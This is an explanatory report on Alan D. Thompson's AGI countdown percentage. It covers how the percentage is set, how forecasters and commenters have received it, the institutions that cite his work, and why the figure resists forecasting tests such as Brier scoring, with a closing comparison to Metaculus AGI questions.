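# How forecasters and critics have received LifeArchitect.ai's AGI countdown

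## What the countdown measures and how it has moved

"Alan's conservative countdown to AGI" is a web page that gives a single percentage for how near the world is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a human. Alan D. Thompson, an Australian AI commentator and consultant, has kept it since 2020 on his site, LifeArchitect.ai. He last updated it on 11 November 2026, and the figure that month was 99%.

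Thompson writes in *AI Consultant*, the biography on his site, that he has a bachelor's degree in computer science, AI and psychology from Edith Cowan University and a doctorate from Emerson, and that he chaired the gifted families committee of Mensa International, the high-IQ society, before returning to AI in 2020. He calls himself an independent researcher. He publishes a newsletter, *The Memo*, and the Models Table, a list of large language models separate from the countdown. In *How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI* (2024), he wrote that his full-time "job" is to track the milestones on the way to superintelligence.

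### How an entry moves the number

Thompson's *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (2020–2026) has a long table below its headline figure, with the newest row at the top. Each row is a milestone entry with a date, a short account of some development in AI, and links. Thompson gives each entry either a percentage or the label INFO, which marks news that he thinks is worth keeping but that does not change the count.

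When a new model, robot or paper comes out, Thompson writes an entry and either raises the percentage or, as often happens, repeats the old one. He kept the figure at 94% in his entry for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, and explained that he would wait for "further average human-like capabilities", for example in a robot, before raising it. He publishes no rule for how many points a development is worth, so the size of each step is his own judgement.

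Two steps from 2026 show how this works. On 30 July, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2, a set of models that control a whole humanoid robot, and published success rates for individual tasks. Two weeks later, Thompson (2026) headed an issue of *The Memo* "AGI: 97 ➜ 98%" and named the robot models as the reason. The *Memo* of 16 January 2026 had carried the header "AGI: 96 ➜ 97%", and the countdown's earliest entry at 97% concerns a partnership in which Google and the robot maker Boston Dynamics aimed to put Gemini Robotics models into the Atlas humanoid. Thompson added that point for a plan, before anyone had shown Atlas working with the models.

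The entries are a more reliable source for old values than the headline number, which is animated, so a saved copy of the page can show a number from before the animation finishes. A March 2025 copy of *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* has 63% at the top, but the newest percentage entry beneath it is 92%.

### An average human with a working body

Thompson defines AGI as a machine that "performs at the level of an average (median) human". He uses artificial superintelligence (ASI) to mean a machine at the level of an expert in practically any field. He tracks ASI on a separate page, *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* (2024), a checklist of fifty items ranging from a first major mathematical proof to faster-than-light travel.

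Because of this division, the countdown hardly moved in 2026 even as AI systems made discoveries that no average person could make. Thompson records such feats on the ASI checklist, which he now updates more often than the countdown. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to partners in September 2026, he noted its score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and left the countdown at 98%.

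Thompson's definition of AGI requires a machine to match the median human and to have embodiment, the ability to act in the physical world through a robot body. Many other definitions don't require embodiment. Under his fuller definition, the machine must understand the world as well as "any human", which is a higher bar than the median human, and be able to interact with it physically.

Thompson prints a reader's objection to this requirement. The reader argued that Stephen Hawking lost the use of his body but nobody would say he lost any intelligence, and that putting GPT-4 in a robot would likewise make it more useful but no smarter. Thompson gives three answers. First, intelligence may include dealing with new situations, some of which are physical. Second, Hawking had about two decades in a healthy body before he became ill, and might not have made his discoveries without them. Third,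 the major IQ tests for under-18s ask the child to handle blocks and other objects. The first answer supports the requirement best, since it follows directly from a broad reading of "general". The second concerns how a mind forms, not whether a finished one needs a body. The third shows what psychologists ask of children, but a critic could reply that blocks are just a convenient way to put a question to a six-year-old. The two sides disagree about a definition, which no experiment on a robot would settle.

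Thompson illustrates the median human with a 30-year-old woman from India who works as a product manager, or perhaps in agriculture or medicine. She speaks two languages, will read 700 books in her lifetime and can hold about seven items in working memory. Her IQ is around 100, and her score on the SAT, the American college admission test, is about 1050 out of 1600. She can make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, but she cannot build a house.

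A grid beneath the portrait turns most of this into a year-by-year checklist for machines and adds sight, hearing, taste, touch, smell and the sense of where one's limbs are. It also includes truthfulness, without the invented facts that language models produce. The two household jobs come last, and the robot must do them autonomously and without a pre-programmed routine. The coffee task comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who proposed testing for AGI by having a machine enter an unfamiliar house, find what it needs and make a cup.

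Thompson's demanding definition makes him stricter than several prominent people in the industry. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man offered a definition or a test. Thompson collects such declarations and files them as INFO. In March 2026 he filed an earlier one from Huang and one from Mark Gubrud, who says he invented the term AGI, and the count stayed at 97%.

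### From 39% to 99%

Thompson gives the first 10% to foundational work by Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other pioneers. Google's Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models rest, brought the count to 20%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 brought it to 30% in November 2020. The countdown itself dates from 2020, so he must have assigned the earliest values looking back. Since then the entries give this path:

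| Date | Countdown | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 39% | |
| December 2023 | 64% | +25 |
| December 2024 | 88% | +24 |
| November 2025 | 96% | +8 |
| November 2026 | 99% | +3 |

The biggest single increase since GPT-3 came in May 2022, when Thompson raised the count from 31% to 39% for DeepMind's Gato. Gato was one model that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Other systems did each of these things better, but Thompson raised the count because of Gato's range, and he called it the first generalist agent.

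Thompson raised the countdown from 42% to 48% in March 2023 for GPT-4, citing Microsoft researchers who had written that the model could reasonably pass for an early and incomplete form of AGI. He also noted that language models still had no bodies, which they would need for the countdown to reach 60%. Markers further down the page put a helpful, honest and harmless model at around 50%, a language model in an autonomous body at around 60%, and Wozniak's coffee test at around 80%.

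In September 2024 OpenAI's o1, a text model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, moved the count from 76% to 81%, past the coffee marker. Thompson's main evidence was his own ALPrompts, short sets of hard questions. No earlier model had scored more than two out of five on the current set. Thompson reported that o1 consistently got all of them right, and wrote that he would be "re-evaluating my life's work". He also cited results from standard exams, including a law school admission score high enough for entry to Mensa. The same month he had logged a video of a humanoid robot, 1X's NEO, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, but as INFO and with a question mark over part of the task.

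After that, the source of the points changed. Between March 2025 and July 2026 the count rose from 91% to 98%, and six of those seven points came with entries about robots. The other came with Nested Learning, a Google DeepMind design that lets a model keep learning while in use. Purely intellectual achievements no longer raised the count. When models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, Thompson recorded the result but left the count at 94%.

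In September 2026, Thompson concluded that no public text-only test remained on which the average human reliably beats the best models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 86.6% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about space, time and social situations, compared with 83.7% for a group of nine ordinary people. He reached this conclusion despite the small size of the group and a margin of only about three points.

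He then named what was missing, with the count at 98%: embodiment, adaptive learning and sensory grounding. He has been fairly specific about embodiment. The robot in the Gemini Robotics 2 tests succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Driving screws is much of the work of assembling furniture, so he ruled that the IKEA test "remains open". Adaptive learning means that a model keeps acquiring skills after its training ends. In April 2026 ByteDance and Peking University published a method that lets a model adjust some of its internal weights as it reads. Thompson called it a stepping stone and gave it no points. He has written least about sensory grounding, though his grid of basic human abilities includes taste, touch and smell. He has added one point since September, which leaves one for whatever he still considers unfinished.

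The steps have shrunk, so projecting the count forward from its earlier pace gives dates that are too early. At its 2023 pace of 25 points a year, the count would have reached 100% around May 2025. In 2023, readers made more careful projections, which Thompson posted. Dennis Xiloj gave the milestones to GPT-4 and got AGI dates of July 2025 and then January 2025. Another reader fitted a curve and got October 2026, and a fourth projection gave July 2026. All four dates have passed with the count short of 100%. The steps may have shrunk because the last abilities are harder, or because Thompson awarded smaller increases as he had fewer points left to give, and the entries alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

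### A share of progress, or a probability

As those failed dates show, the countdown's percentage describes progress toward AGI, not the probability that AGI will arrive by a given date. A climber who has done 99% of an ascent may have an even chance of reaching the summit before dark, or none if the last stretch is sheer ice. Likewise, 99% on the countdown does not mean that AGI is 99% likely to arrive this year or next, or that 1% of the work or the waiting is left.

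Thompson mostly treats the figure as a measure of progress. *The sky is massive* (Thompson, 2026), his report on the first half of 2026, describes the countdown as a record of AI "working its way toward" the level of a median human. Yet the report opens with a passage, credited to an article on his own site, according to which independent estimates "placed AGI probability above 80% by 2024". The passage does not identify those estimates. The countdown did reach 81% in September 2024, and if that is one of the figures meant, the passage presents a measure of progress as a probability. A casual reader could easily make the same mistake, since both are expressed as percentages.

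The difference determines how one can check the number. People who study forecasting check probabilities for calibration, meaning that about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. To count outcomes, they need resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for settling each question. They could count a forecast that gives a 70% chance that a robot will assemble a named IKEA bookcase in a stranger's flat by a fixed date. They could not count a report that the world is 99% of the way to AGI as stated, because it gives no probability for any event and no date by which to check.

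## Who has taken up the countdown and who has dismissed it

There is little public comment on the countdown. The clearest recommendation and the bluntest dismissals come from pseudonymous commenters in one thread on a prediction market. Thompson's newsletter reaches many more readers, but receiving the number doesn't mean they believe it.

### The case for following it

Hardly any supporters have explained their reasons at length, but the page and the way readers use it make the appeal fairly clear. The countdown gives people who want to keep up with AI a single figure that anyone can follow, instead of dozens of benchmarks that each have their own scale. It also reaches a large audience through *The Memo*, which Thompson says in *AI Consultant* has more than 10,000 subscribers in 147 countries.

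Readers who doubt the figure can also check the evidence behind it. In November 2026, for example, Thompson wrote an entry on LingBot-Touch, a small model from China's Ant Group that gives robots a sense of touch. He reports in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* that the model raised the success rates of existing robot systems by 14 to 25 points on tasks such as turning a key in a lock. He links to a video, the technical report and the code, and notes that robots still can't feel temperature or texture well enough. He also sometimes corrects himself publicly. His May 2024 entry for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles text, images and sound, has a note marked "Amended" in which he calls the model a minor update.

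Because the entries are dated, readers can also treat the list as data, as some did in 2023 when they projected AGI arrival dates from it. Only three people are known to have done this.

The countdown also covers physical work, which most AI tests leave out. Many people earn their living by lifting, cleaning, driving and building, so a supporter can fairly say that a machine unable to do any of this does not yet match an average person. One of the entries at 99%, from September 2026, is about Helix 2.5, a system from the robot company Figure. Figure's humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never entered before.

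Some people in robotics measure progress in a similar way. In October 2026 Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said that robots would have their breakthrough when they could do 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings on spoken instructions alone. Thompson compared this standard to his own coffee and furniture tests. Wang's standard lends some support to what Thompson measures, but none to the figure of 99%, since Wang was not commenting on the countdown.

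### The exchange on Manifold

On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, 309 traders had taken part in the market *Will we get AGI before 2027?* by May 2026. In the comments, a user whom others call OneGuy asked how the market's creator was tracking whether AGI had been achieved, and suggested Thompson's countdown. The comment is undated, but it is below a discussion of OpenAI's o3 model and the newest comments seem to be at the top, so it probably dates from early 2025 or before.

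The creator thanked OneGuy for the link and called the idea interesting, but thought the embodiment requirement was incorrect. The creator had not yet found a set of criteria that "really clicks", wanted to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means, and planned to link to a suitable list or write one. The creator invited suggestions, and one user later proposed that an AGI should be capable of "full autonomy", meaning that it could pursue long-term plans as well as a person can. Another took AGI to mean at least human level in everything, but wasn't sure whether that meant the average human or the best one.

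The Manifold market did not adopt the countdown. Its description defines AGI as a system that can perform "any intellectual task that a human being can" and contains no physical requirement. The market's creator has since left, and in November 2025 a moderator tied its outcome to a separate Manifold question about the year AGI arrives.

The creator gave no argument against embodiment, so the comment adds little to the Stephen Hawking objection that Thompson had already answered on his page. But in October 2026 Thompson wrote that the final 1% depends on "a single demonstration of multi-step fine motor assembly", a physical task. Someone who drops the physical requirement but accepts the rest of his reasoning should therefore conclude that AGI is already here. Someone who rejects both the requirement and that conclusion must also disagree with Thompson about mental abilities.

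Commenters in the thread then discussed Thompson himself. A user called JoeM6d6e dismissed him as a motivational speaker. Someone, apparently OneGuy, replied that Thompson is a professor with a background in human intelligence who has worked with Mensa and child prodigies, and that he is probably more qualified to speak about AGI than a computer scientist. In another comment, a user wrote that Thompson's videos from a few years earlier suggested a poor record of near-term predictions.

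The claim that Thompson is a professor appears to be wrong. He lists no professorship in *AI Consultant*, where he describes himself as "unaffiliated with any institution". In *Media*, a page of publicity material for publishers and conference organisers, he gives his job title as "AI Consultant". The rest of the defence describes his career accurately. His years with Mensa are relevant to the part of the countdown that draws on IQ tests and the abilities of a median person, but much less relevant to judging how close a robot is to assembling a bookcase. The contrast with computer scientists is also misplaced, because Thompson studied computer science.

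JoeM6d6e's label is partly right, since Thompson does give talks for a living. *Technical highlights* (Thompson, 2025), a two-page summary of his career, lists keynotes for an Ernst & Young audience of 700 and a software conference in Belgium with 4,000 delegates. But these talks were about AI, and being a paid speaker doesn't make his 99% figure more or less sensible.

The remark about his predictions could matter more, because he sets the size of every step on the countdown by judgement. If he had repeatedly predicted too much too soon, readers would have reason to suspect that his steps are too large. But the commenter named no video or prediction, so the remark is one person's impression.

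### Other forums and the press

No readable thread or article about the countdown turned up on r/singularity (a Reddit forum on rapid AI progress), the discussion site LessWrong or the technology news site NextBigFuture.

In May 2026, a user called k2xl submitted *Alan's ASI checklist (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024) to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The page is Thompson's superintelligence checklist, which is separate from his countdown. The submission had no comments and one point, which every submission gets automatically. This isn't evidence of what programmers think of the countdown, and many submissions to the site get as little attention.

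Thompson has had a fair amount of media exposure, but the examples he gives mostly concern work other than the countdown. In *AI Consultant* he lists appearances on *60 Minutes*, the Australian broadcaster ABC and the series *Child Genius*, all in connection with gifted children. His best-known AI videos feature Leta, an on-screen character he built on GPT-3, and have had more than five million views. He also notes that *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a popular American podcast, described him as a "hyper-optimist". The label fits awkwardly with his description of the countdown as conservative, but it refers to his outlook rather than the countdown figure.

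Some of the praise for Thompson may be his own wording. The government of Australia's Northern Territory has a profile headed *Dr Alan D Thompson* that calls him "a world expert in artificial intelligence". Thompson uses the same phrase about himself at the foot of the countdown page, and he invites publishers to copy his publicity material without checking with him first. The profile shows that an official body was willing to promote him, but it is weak evidence that anyone there had assessed his work. In *Technical highlights*, he also quotes a recommendation from IBM of him as a speaker and praise from NASA for his "AI knowledge and analyses". He doesn't name the people who gave these quotes, and neither quote mentions the countdown.

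### What the institutions cite

Thompson makes his largest claims of influence at the top of his countdown page, *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, under the headline figure. In March 2025 he described himself there as "cited in the new G7 AI doc". By November 2026 he had replaced this with the claim that his work "guides official AI policy for Microsoft, Harvard, MIT, UN, G7". The earlier claim is true, but the documents he offers as evidence do not support the later one.

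The G7 document is a report with non-binding recommendations, written by eight outside experts for the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 countries. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking*, Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues (2024) cite Thompson once, in a passage on whether a few companies might come to control the supply of training data. They use an estimate from his 2024 report *What's in GPT-5?* that future models may rely on synthetic data, which AI systems generate, for up to 70% of their training needs. A few pages earlier, they warn that synthetic data has "significant limitations". The countdown is not in their list of sources.

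The Microsoft citation is similarly small. *MEDEC* (2024) tests how well language models find and correct mistakes in clinical notes. The researchers wanted to show roughly how large each model was, but companies such as OpenAI do not publish those numbers, so the researchers used estimates from public articles. A footnote lists Thompson's page on OpenAI's o1 as one of five web sources. The estimates do not affect the models' scores, and the researchers include them only as context, adding that they "cannot vouch for their accuracy."

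On the countdown page, Thompson writes that Apple used his research as "the foundation for their visualizations" in a September 2024 paper. This is evidently *UI-JEPA* by Fu, Anantha and colleagues (2024), who built a small model that infers what a user is trying to do from a recording of their phone screen. Their charts compare it with larger models by size, speed and accuracy. The sizes are estimates from public information, according to a footnote, and Thompson says they came from his analysis of leading models. Even then, "foundation" is too strong a word, because his figures would cover only one of the three axes, and the researchers measured speed and accuracy themselves.

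Thompson's claim in *AI Consultant* that the US government refers to his work is weaker still. His link leads to a 2023 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which is a private non-profit organisation despite its name. According to *Technical highlights*, the paper cites his illustrated overview of ChatGPT. The economist Anton Korinek wrote the paper and later sat on the G7 panel, so he may be responsible for two of Thompson's most prominent citations.

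On the countdown page, he lists RAND, an American policy research organisation, among the think tanks that "frequently cite" his research and among the readers of *The Memo*. In *Technical highlights*, where he goes through his citations one by one, he lists RAND only as a reader.

Thompson wrote that summary to impress potential clients. In it he lists his dataset reports, the Models Table, the newsletter and citations from five organisations, but not the countdown. If a major institution had cited the countdown by 2025, he would very likely have said so.

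Researchers who need the size of a secret model have few places to look, and Thompson collects such estimates in one place. They can use his figures, even with a warning attached, without holding any view on how near AGI is. Their citations show that researchers use his reference work, but they aren't evidence for the countdown's percentage, which those researchers never mention.

He may have more influence in private. His client list in *Technical highlights* includes a sovereign wealth fund and "Major UN, EU, G7 governments", and he says non-disclosure agreements cover many of these engagements. Outsiders therefore cannot check what he advised or whether the countdown came up.

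### Talk about AGI dates

If the countdown shaped people's expectations, they would probably mention it when explaining why they changed their minds about AGI. In one small test of this, a trader in the Manifold thread asked why the market's price had fallen during 2025. Others cited fading excitement over o3, disappointment with the models that followed, and the creator's departure, which left cautious moderators to settle the question. Nobody mentioned the countdown, although it kept rising that year. Someone who later argued that AGI had arrived posted an article from the journal *Nature*.

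The G7 panel did not adopt Thompson's view of AGI either. In December 2024, when the countdown stood at 88%, Videgaray and colleagues asked governments to prepare for several possible futures, including gradual progress with limited disruption, near-human performance in 20 years and, in the fastest case, AGI within three to five years. They also called general-purpose household robots "not imminent". Less than two years later, Figure's robots were making beds in unfamiliar homes. Doing three kinds of chore does not make a robot general-purpose, but on household robots Thompson's optimism has so far proved more accurate than the panel's caution.

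## The criticism that the percentages are subjective and cannot be tested

The objection is that the percentage is one man's opinion and that no event could show it to be wrong. No named forecaster or researcher seems to have published a full critique of how Thompson sets the percentages, and the Manifold commenter who doubted his record of predictions gave no examples. Readers can check much of the objection themselves, because Thompson has left years of dated entries on the page.

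### One judge and no scale of points

In *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, Thompson usually explains why a development matters, but not why it earns one point instead of four. In December 2023 he added three points for FunSearch, a DeepMind system that used a language model to make a new mathematical discovery. In February 2024 he added four for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and a month later he added one for Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that he ranked above GPT-4. Because there is no rule for assigning points, someone else with the same news and the same definition of AGI could reasonably have given Claude four points and Sora one.

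The definition doesn't settle the matter either, because Thompson's target is the median human, but he has awarded many points for work far above that level. In December 2023 he raised the count from 56% to 61% because Google's Gemini Ultra had scored 90.04% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. In the same entry he puts average humans at 34.5%, labelled AGI, and experts at 89.8%, labelled ASI. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4%. By his own labels, models had passed the median human on this exam well before Gemini Ultra, and he gave the five points for a step from near-expert to expert performance.

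He also treated such feats inconsistently. In July 2024 he added a percentage point when DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but a year later he added nothing for gold. In between, he added a point for the first AI-written paper to pass human peer review, which the median human could not have written.

Relying on judgement is not a serious fault by itself, since good forecasters do it all the time and researchers can still score the probabilities they give. Researchers usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

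Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a robot will pass a specified kitchen test by the end of June. The score is (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the robot passes and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A single score is weak evidence of skill, but over many such forecasts a well-calibrated forecaster would average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would average 0.25.

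In October 2025 Thompson put the world at 95% of the way to AGI. A critic would have to add an event and a date before scoring that figure. If it meant a 95% chance of AGI by the end of 2025, its Brier score would be 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1, because AGI had not arrived by Thompson's own count. If it meant a 95% chance by the end of 2030, it could not be scored yet, and it would get an excellent 0.0025 if AGI arrived by then. Thompson made neither claim, so it would be unfair to give him either score.

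Reaching 100% would not settle the question either, because Thompson decides when the count gets there. In October 2026 he said the final point depends on one demonstration of multi-step assembly. That condition is much closer to a test than the percentage is, but he would still decide whether a particular robot video met it.

### Dates that readers took from it

Readers who projected AGI dates from the entries in 2023 made the count testable. The table lists their four dates, each beside the figure Thompson had reached by then.

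| Made in | By | Date for 100% | Countdown at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Dennis Xiloj, with GPT-4 | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | BeginningInfluence55 | October 2026 | 99% |
| October 2023 | SecretMan | July 2026 | 97–98% |
| December 2023 | Dennis Xiloj, with GPT-4 | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

The last projection was the most optimistic and missed by the most. Thompson had added eight points that December, so anyone extending the line then started from an unusually steep stretch. BeginningInfluence55's curve, a polynomial that could bend with the data and that Thompson introduced as "more conservative", came within a point. That is a good result, but the reader had predicted Thompson's scoring. Even if the count had reached exactly 100% in October 2026, it would have taken separate evidence to show that AGI existed.

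A reader who extrapolated from the count at the end of 2024 would also have predicted the wrong date. The count had risen 49 points in the previous 24 months, or about two a month, so at that pace the remaining 12 would have taken until mid-2025. In the next 23 months Thompson added only 11, or about one every two months. At this pace the last point would come in January 2027, but the earlier extrapolations failed, which is a good reason not to put much weight on this date.

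### Markers that the entries do not match

Thompson attaches abilities to some of the percentages, which gives readers another way to check his count. If the count measures progress consistently, each ability should appear at roughly the percentage he attached it to.

The definitions are themselves a problem. Thompson's fuller definition of AGI sets the bar at "any human", which includes experts, so a machine that met it would also count as superintelligent by his standard. AGI could then not arrive before ASI, and separate trackers for the two would make little sense. In practice he seems to use the median human. In October 2025, for instance, he objected to a rival AGI score from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues partly because they set the target at a well-educated expert.

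The markers at 50%, 60% and 80% fit the later entries to different degrees:

- **Around 50%, a helpful, honest and harmless model.** Thompson says the focus here is on truthfulness. The count reached 50% in June 2023 with a Harvard method for pushing a model's internal signals toward true answers. But in February 2025, with the count at 90%, he recorded a hallucination rate of 19% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on PersonQA, a test designed to draw out invented facts. His grid of human abilities appears to have a tick for truthfulness only in 2026.
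- **Around 60%, a language model in an autonomous body.** Thompson had made a body a requirement for this marker, but the count passed it in December 2023 on Gemini Ultra's exam score. He could fairly reply that robots with language models already existed. Two months earlier he had logged Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, running with ChatGPT.
- **Around 80%, Wozniak's coffee test.** The text model o1, not the robot coffee video of the same month, took the count past this marker in September 2024. Thompson's grid appears to mark the task as achieved only in 2026, when the count was at 97% or more.

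The word "around" could cover a small difference, but hardly the 17 points or more between the coffee marker and the year in the grid. Either the count rose faster than the ability did, or Thompson put the marker in the wrong place.

The grid is also inconsistent with his recent notes. It appears to have a tick for IKEA assembly in 2026, but he still called that test open in November. The touch row, which covers temperature, texture and pressure, appears to have a tick for 2025, but in his November 2026 entry on Ant Group's touch model he listed temperature and texture as unfinished. A tick under 2026 may mean that he expects the ability by the end of the year, or he may count a partial ability as enough. The grid has no key explaining what a tick means.

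Changes to old entries are a smaller problem. The amended GPT-4o entry links to an explanation but doesn't itself include the earlier wording or the earlier figure, if there was one. Other edits are not labelled. A March 2025 copy of *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* has an INFO entry from November 2023 in which Thompson called rumours about Q*, a secret OpenAI project, a probable red herring. That entry is missing from the November 2026 copy, which also has a December 2024 entry, about a device that detects smells, that was not there in March 2025.

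Neither edit affects the count. The entries that appear in both copies have the same percentages, and old newsletters match them. Thompson printed 72% at the top of *The Memo* on 1 May 2024, before that month's two increases, and 74% on 11 June, the figure the page now gives for GPT-4o. These records cover only part of the count's history, but they contain no sign that he rewrote old values to make the path look better.

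### "AGI is here", at 55%

Thompson's media release of 25 October 2023, *Artificial general intelligence is here*, is harder to reconcile with the countdown. He defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average human and declares that AI models "are exceeding this already", but a few paragraphs later he gives the countdown as 55%. He had written in *Executive Summary* in March 2023 that AI models had been outperforming the average human since 2020. The countdown stood at 30% when he logged GPT-3 in 2020.

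Thompson's later entries don't support the obvious explanation, which is that AI had matched the average mind and the other 45 points were for physical abilities. He might have meant this, since the definition in the release doesn't mention embodiment. But he added 33 points between that release and the end of 2024, and only three came with entries about robots: Spot with ChatGPT, a Figure humanoid with an OpenAI model, and a robot dog that learned to balance on a yoga ball. The other 30 came from systems without a body, such as Gemini Ultra, Sora, o1 and o3, and it is hard to see what those points were for if AI had already matched the average mind.

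His count of 55% was probably more careful than his statement that "AGI is here". In the release, he credited GPT-4 with a result in the 99.9th percentile on the Wechsler adult IQ test. In his September 2024 entry for o1, he noted that earlier models' very high IQ results had covered verbal ability, not the full test. Machines therefore still had room to improve mentally in 2023, and a count of 55% allowed for that.

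### Thompson's own predictions

Thompson's other statements can perhaps be scored even if the count can't. Few of them include dates, and none of the dated ones below includes a probability, so a Brier score can't be calculated.

Thompson came closest to a dated AGI forecast in *The Memo* of 31 October 2023. DeepMind's chief scientist, Shane Legg, had predicted AGI for 2028 or 2029, and Thompson replied that readers could see "my predictions for AGI being achieved much sooner than that" in his countdown. This forecast is still open. If he declares 100% in early 2027, that will be about a year before Legg's range, which may or may not count as "much sooner". The remark also weakens the defence that the countdown only measures progress, because Thompson himself offered it as a prediction.

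In February 2025, when Meta was planning humanoid robots that would run on its language models, Thompson predicted that as soon as "this kind of combination" came to life, "we will hit 100% on this countdown". Within weeks he had logged Figure robots that used a vision-language model to pick up unfamiliar objects, and Gemini Robotics, which Google was developing for humanoids with the robot maker Apptronik. He put the countdown at 90% and 92% for these. On a plain reading the prediction failed, since the combination exists and the count has still not reached 100% about 21 months later. He could defend it by saying that a robot "comes to life" only when it works as well as a person, but the prediction would then be nearly circular, because its condition would be little different from the arrival of AGI.

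He has also underestimated how quickly models would improve. When o1 solved his hardest set of prompts in September 2024, he wrote that he hadn't expected a model to do so "for a long time". With one clear miss that was too early, one that was too late and one forecast still open, there are far too few predictions here for a track record. They give only limited support to the Manifold commenter's suspicion that his near-term predictions are poor.

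Other statements are too vague to score. In *How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI*, he wrote that working to pay for a brick-and-mortar house would look absurd "very soon", but gave no year. In the October 2023 release, he described the countdown's advance as "exponential rather than linear". It has since slowed, but this is poor evidence about AI itself, because a percentage capped at 100 cannot keep accelerating.

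Thompson is quick to notice when other people's dated predictions fail. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said of AI reaching gold-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, "It won't happen this IMO." Four weeks later OpenAI and Google announced that their models had reached that level. Thompson recorded the mistake as an example of how badly humans understand exponential growth. He could show that Tao was wrong only because Tao had named an event and a date.

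### An index with no published weights

In the countdown's favor, Thompson keeps a public record with dates and links, and he holds back from raising the percentage more often than a promoter would. Between January and June 2026 he logged five robot systems at 97% without raising the count again. One of them was T-Rex, from UC Berkeley, NVIDIA and Stanford, which uses a sense of touch to handle delicate objects. It succeeded in 65% of attempts across 12 tasks, such as moving eggs and turning pages, compared with 35% for the best earlier system.

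It is also reasonable to publish a measure of progress that forecasts nothing. A consumer price index is widely accepted even though it doesn't predict next year's prices. But statisticians publish the basket of goods and the weight of each item, so an outsider can recalculate the index or argue that rent should count for more, whereas Thompson has published no weights for his countdown.

His superintelligence checklist comes closer to this. Thompson headed *The Memo* of 24 May 2026 with "AGI: 97%" and, on the next line, "ASI: 0/50 ➜ 2/50". Deciding whether AI has achieved an item takes judgement, but a reader can see which two he counted and dispute either one, which nobody can do with the 97 percentage points.

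Thompson could build a similar count for AGI from his own grid, which has 15 rows: seven for mental abilities, six for the senses and body awareness, and two for household tasks. With equal weights, each row would be worth 6.7 points. The count would be 93% if only furniture assembly were unfinished, and 87% if touch were unfinished too. For the count to reach 99% with assembly unfinished, that row could be worth at most one point. Thompson may have good reasons for weighting it so lightly, but he would have to state them before anyone could judge them.

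*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop into superintelligence over a few years. The team's estimates also rely heavily on personal judgement, but they published the model behind their dates, along with its code. A critic who writes under the name titotal examined the code and argued that one of its growth curves led to superhuman programming within a few years almost regardless of the starting point. Another reader objected that the dates contradicted those from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. A member of the team replied that METR's trend lines leave out how much AI systems would speed up AI research along the way. The dates may still prove wrong, but critics could find a specific assumption and test what happened when they changed it. Someone who thinks that Sora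 deserved one point on the countdown instead of four can only offer a different opinion, because there is no such assumption to change.

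## How it compares with Metaculus, a published AGI score and Epoch AI

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events, people predict when an AI will meet a written list of requirements for AGI. The site has two main AGI questions, and the biggest difference between them is whether the AI needs a robot.

Anthony (2020) set the easier question in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. A single system must complete four tasks, none of which requires a body: pass for a person in a text conversation (a Turing test), work out what the pronouns in tricky sentences refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT after training on fewer than ten past papers, and learn to explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

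The harder question drops the word "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of it, has the full criteria. A single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
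- average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.

One demonstration of the car assembly is enough. A credible statement from the developers can also close the question, as can a majority vote by its author and two AI experts.

Metaculus requires one system that can build a model car and report on its progress. The car task is very close to the IKEA test that Thompson has left open, but he does not require one system to do everything. In September 2026 he wrote in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* that "no single platform is required", so he could count a robot that assembles a bookcase and a language model that passes exams, even if nobody had combined them.

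Each Metaculus forecaster spreads probability over possible dates. The site combines these forecasts into one and reports its median, the date with half the probability on either side.

| Question | Median, October 2025 | Median, second half of 2026 | Middle 50% of the 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

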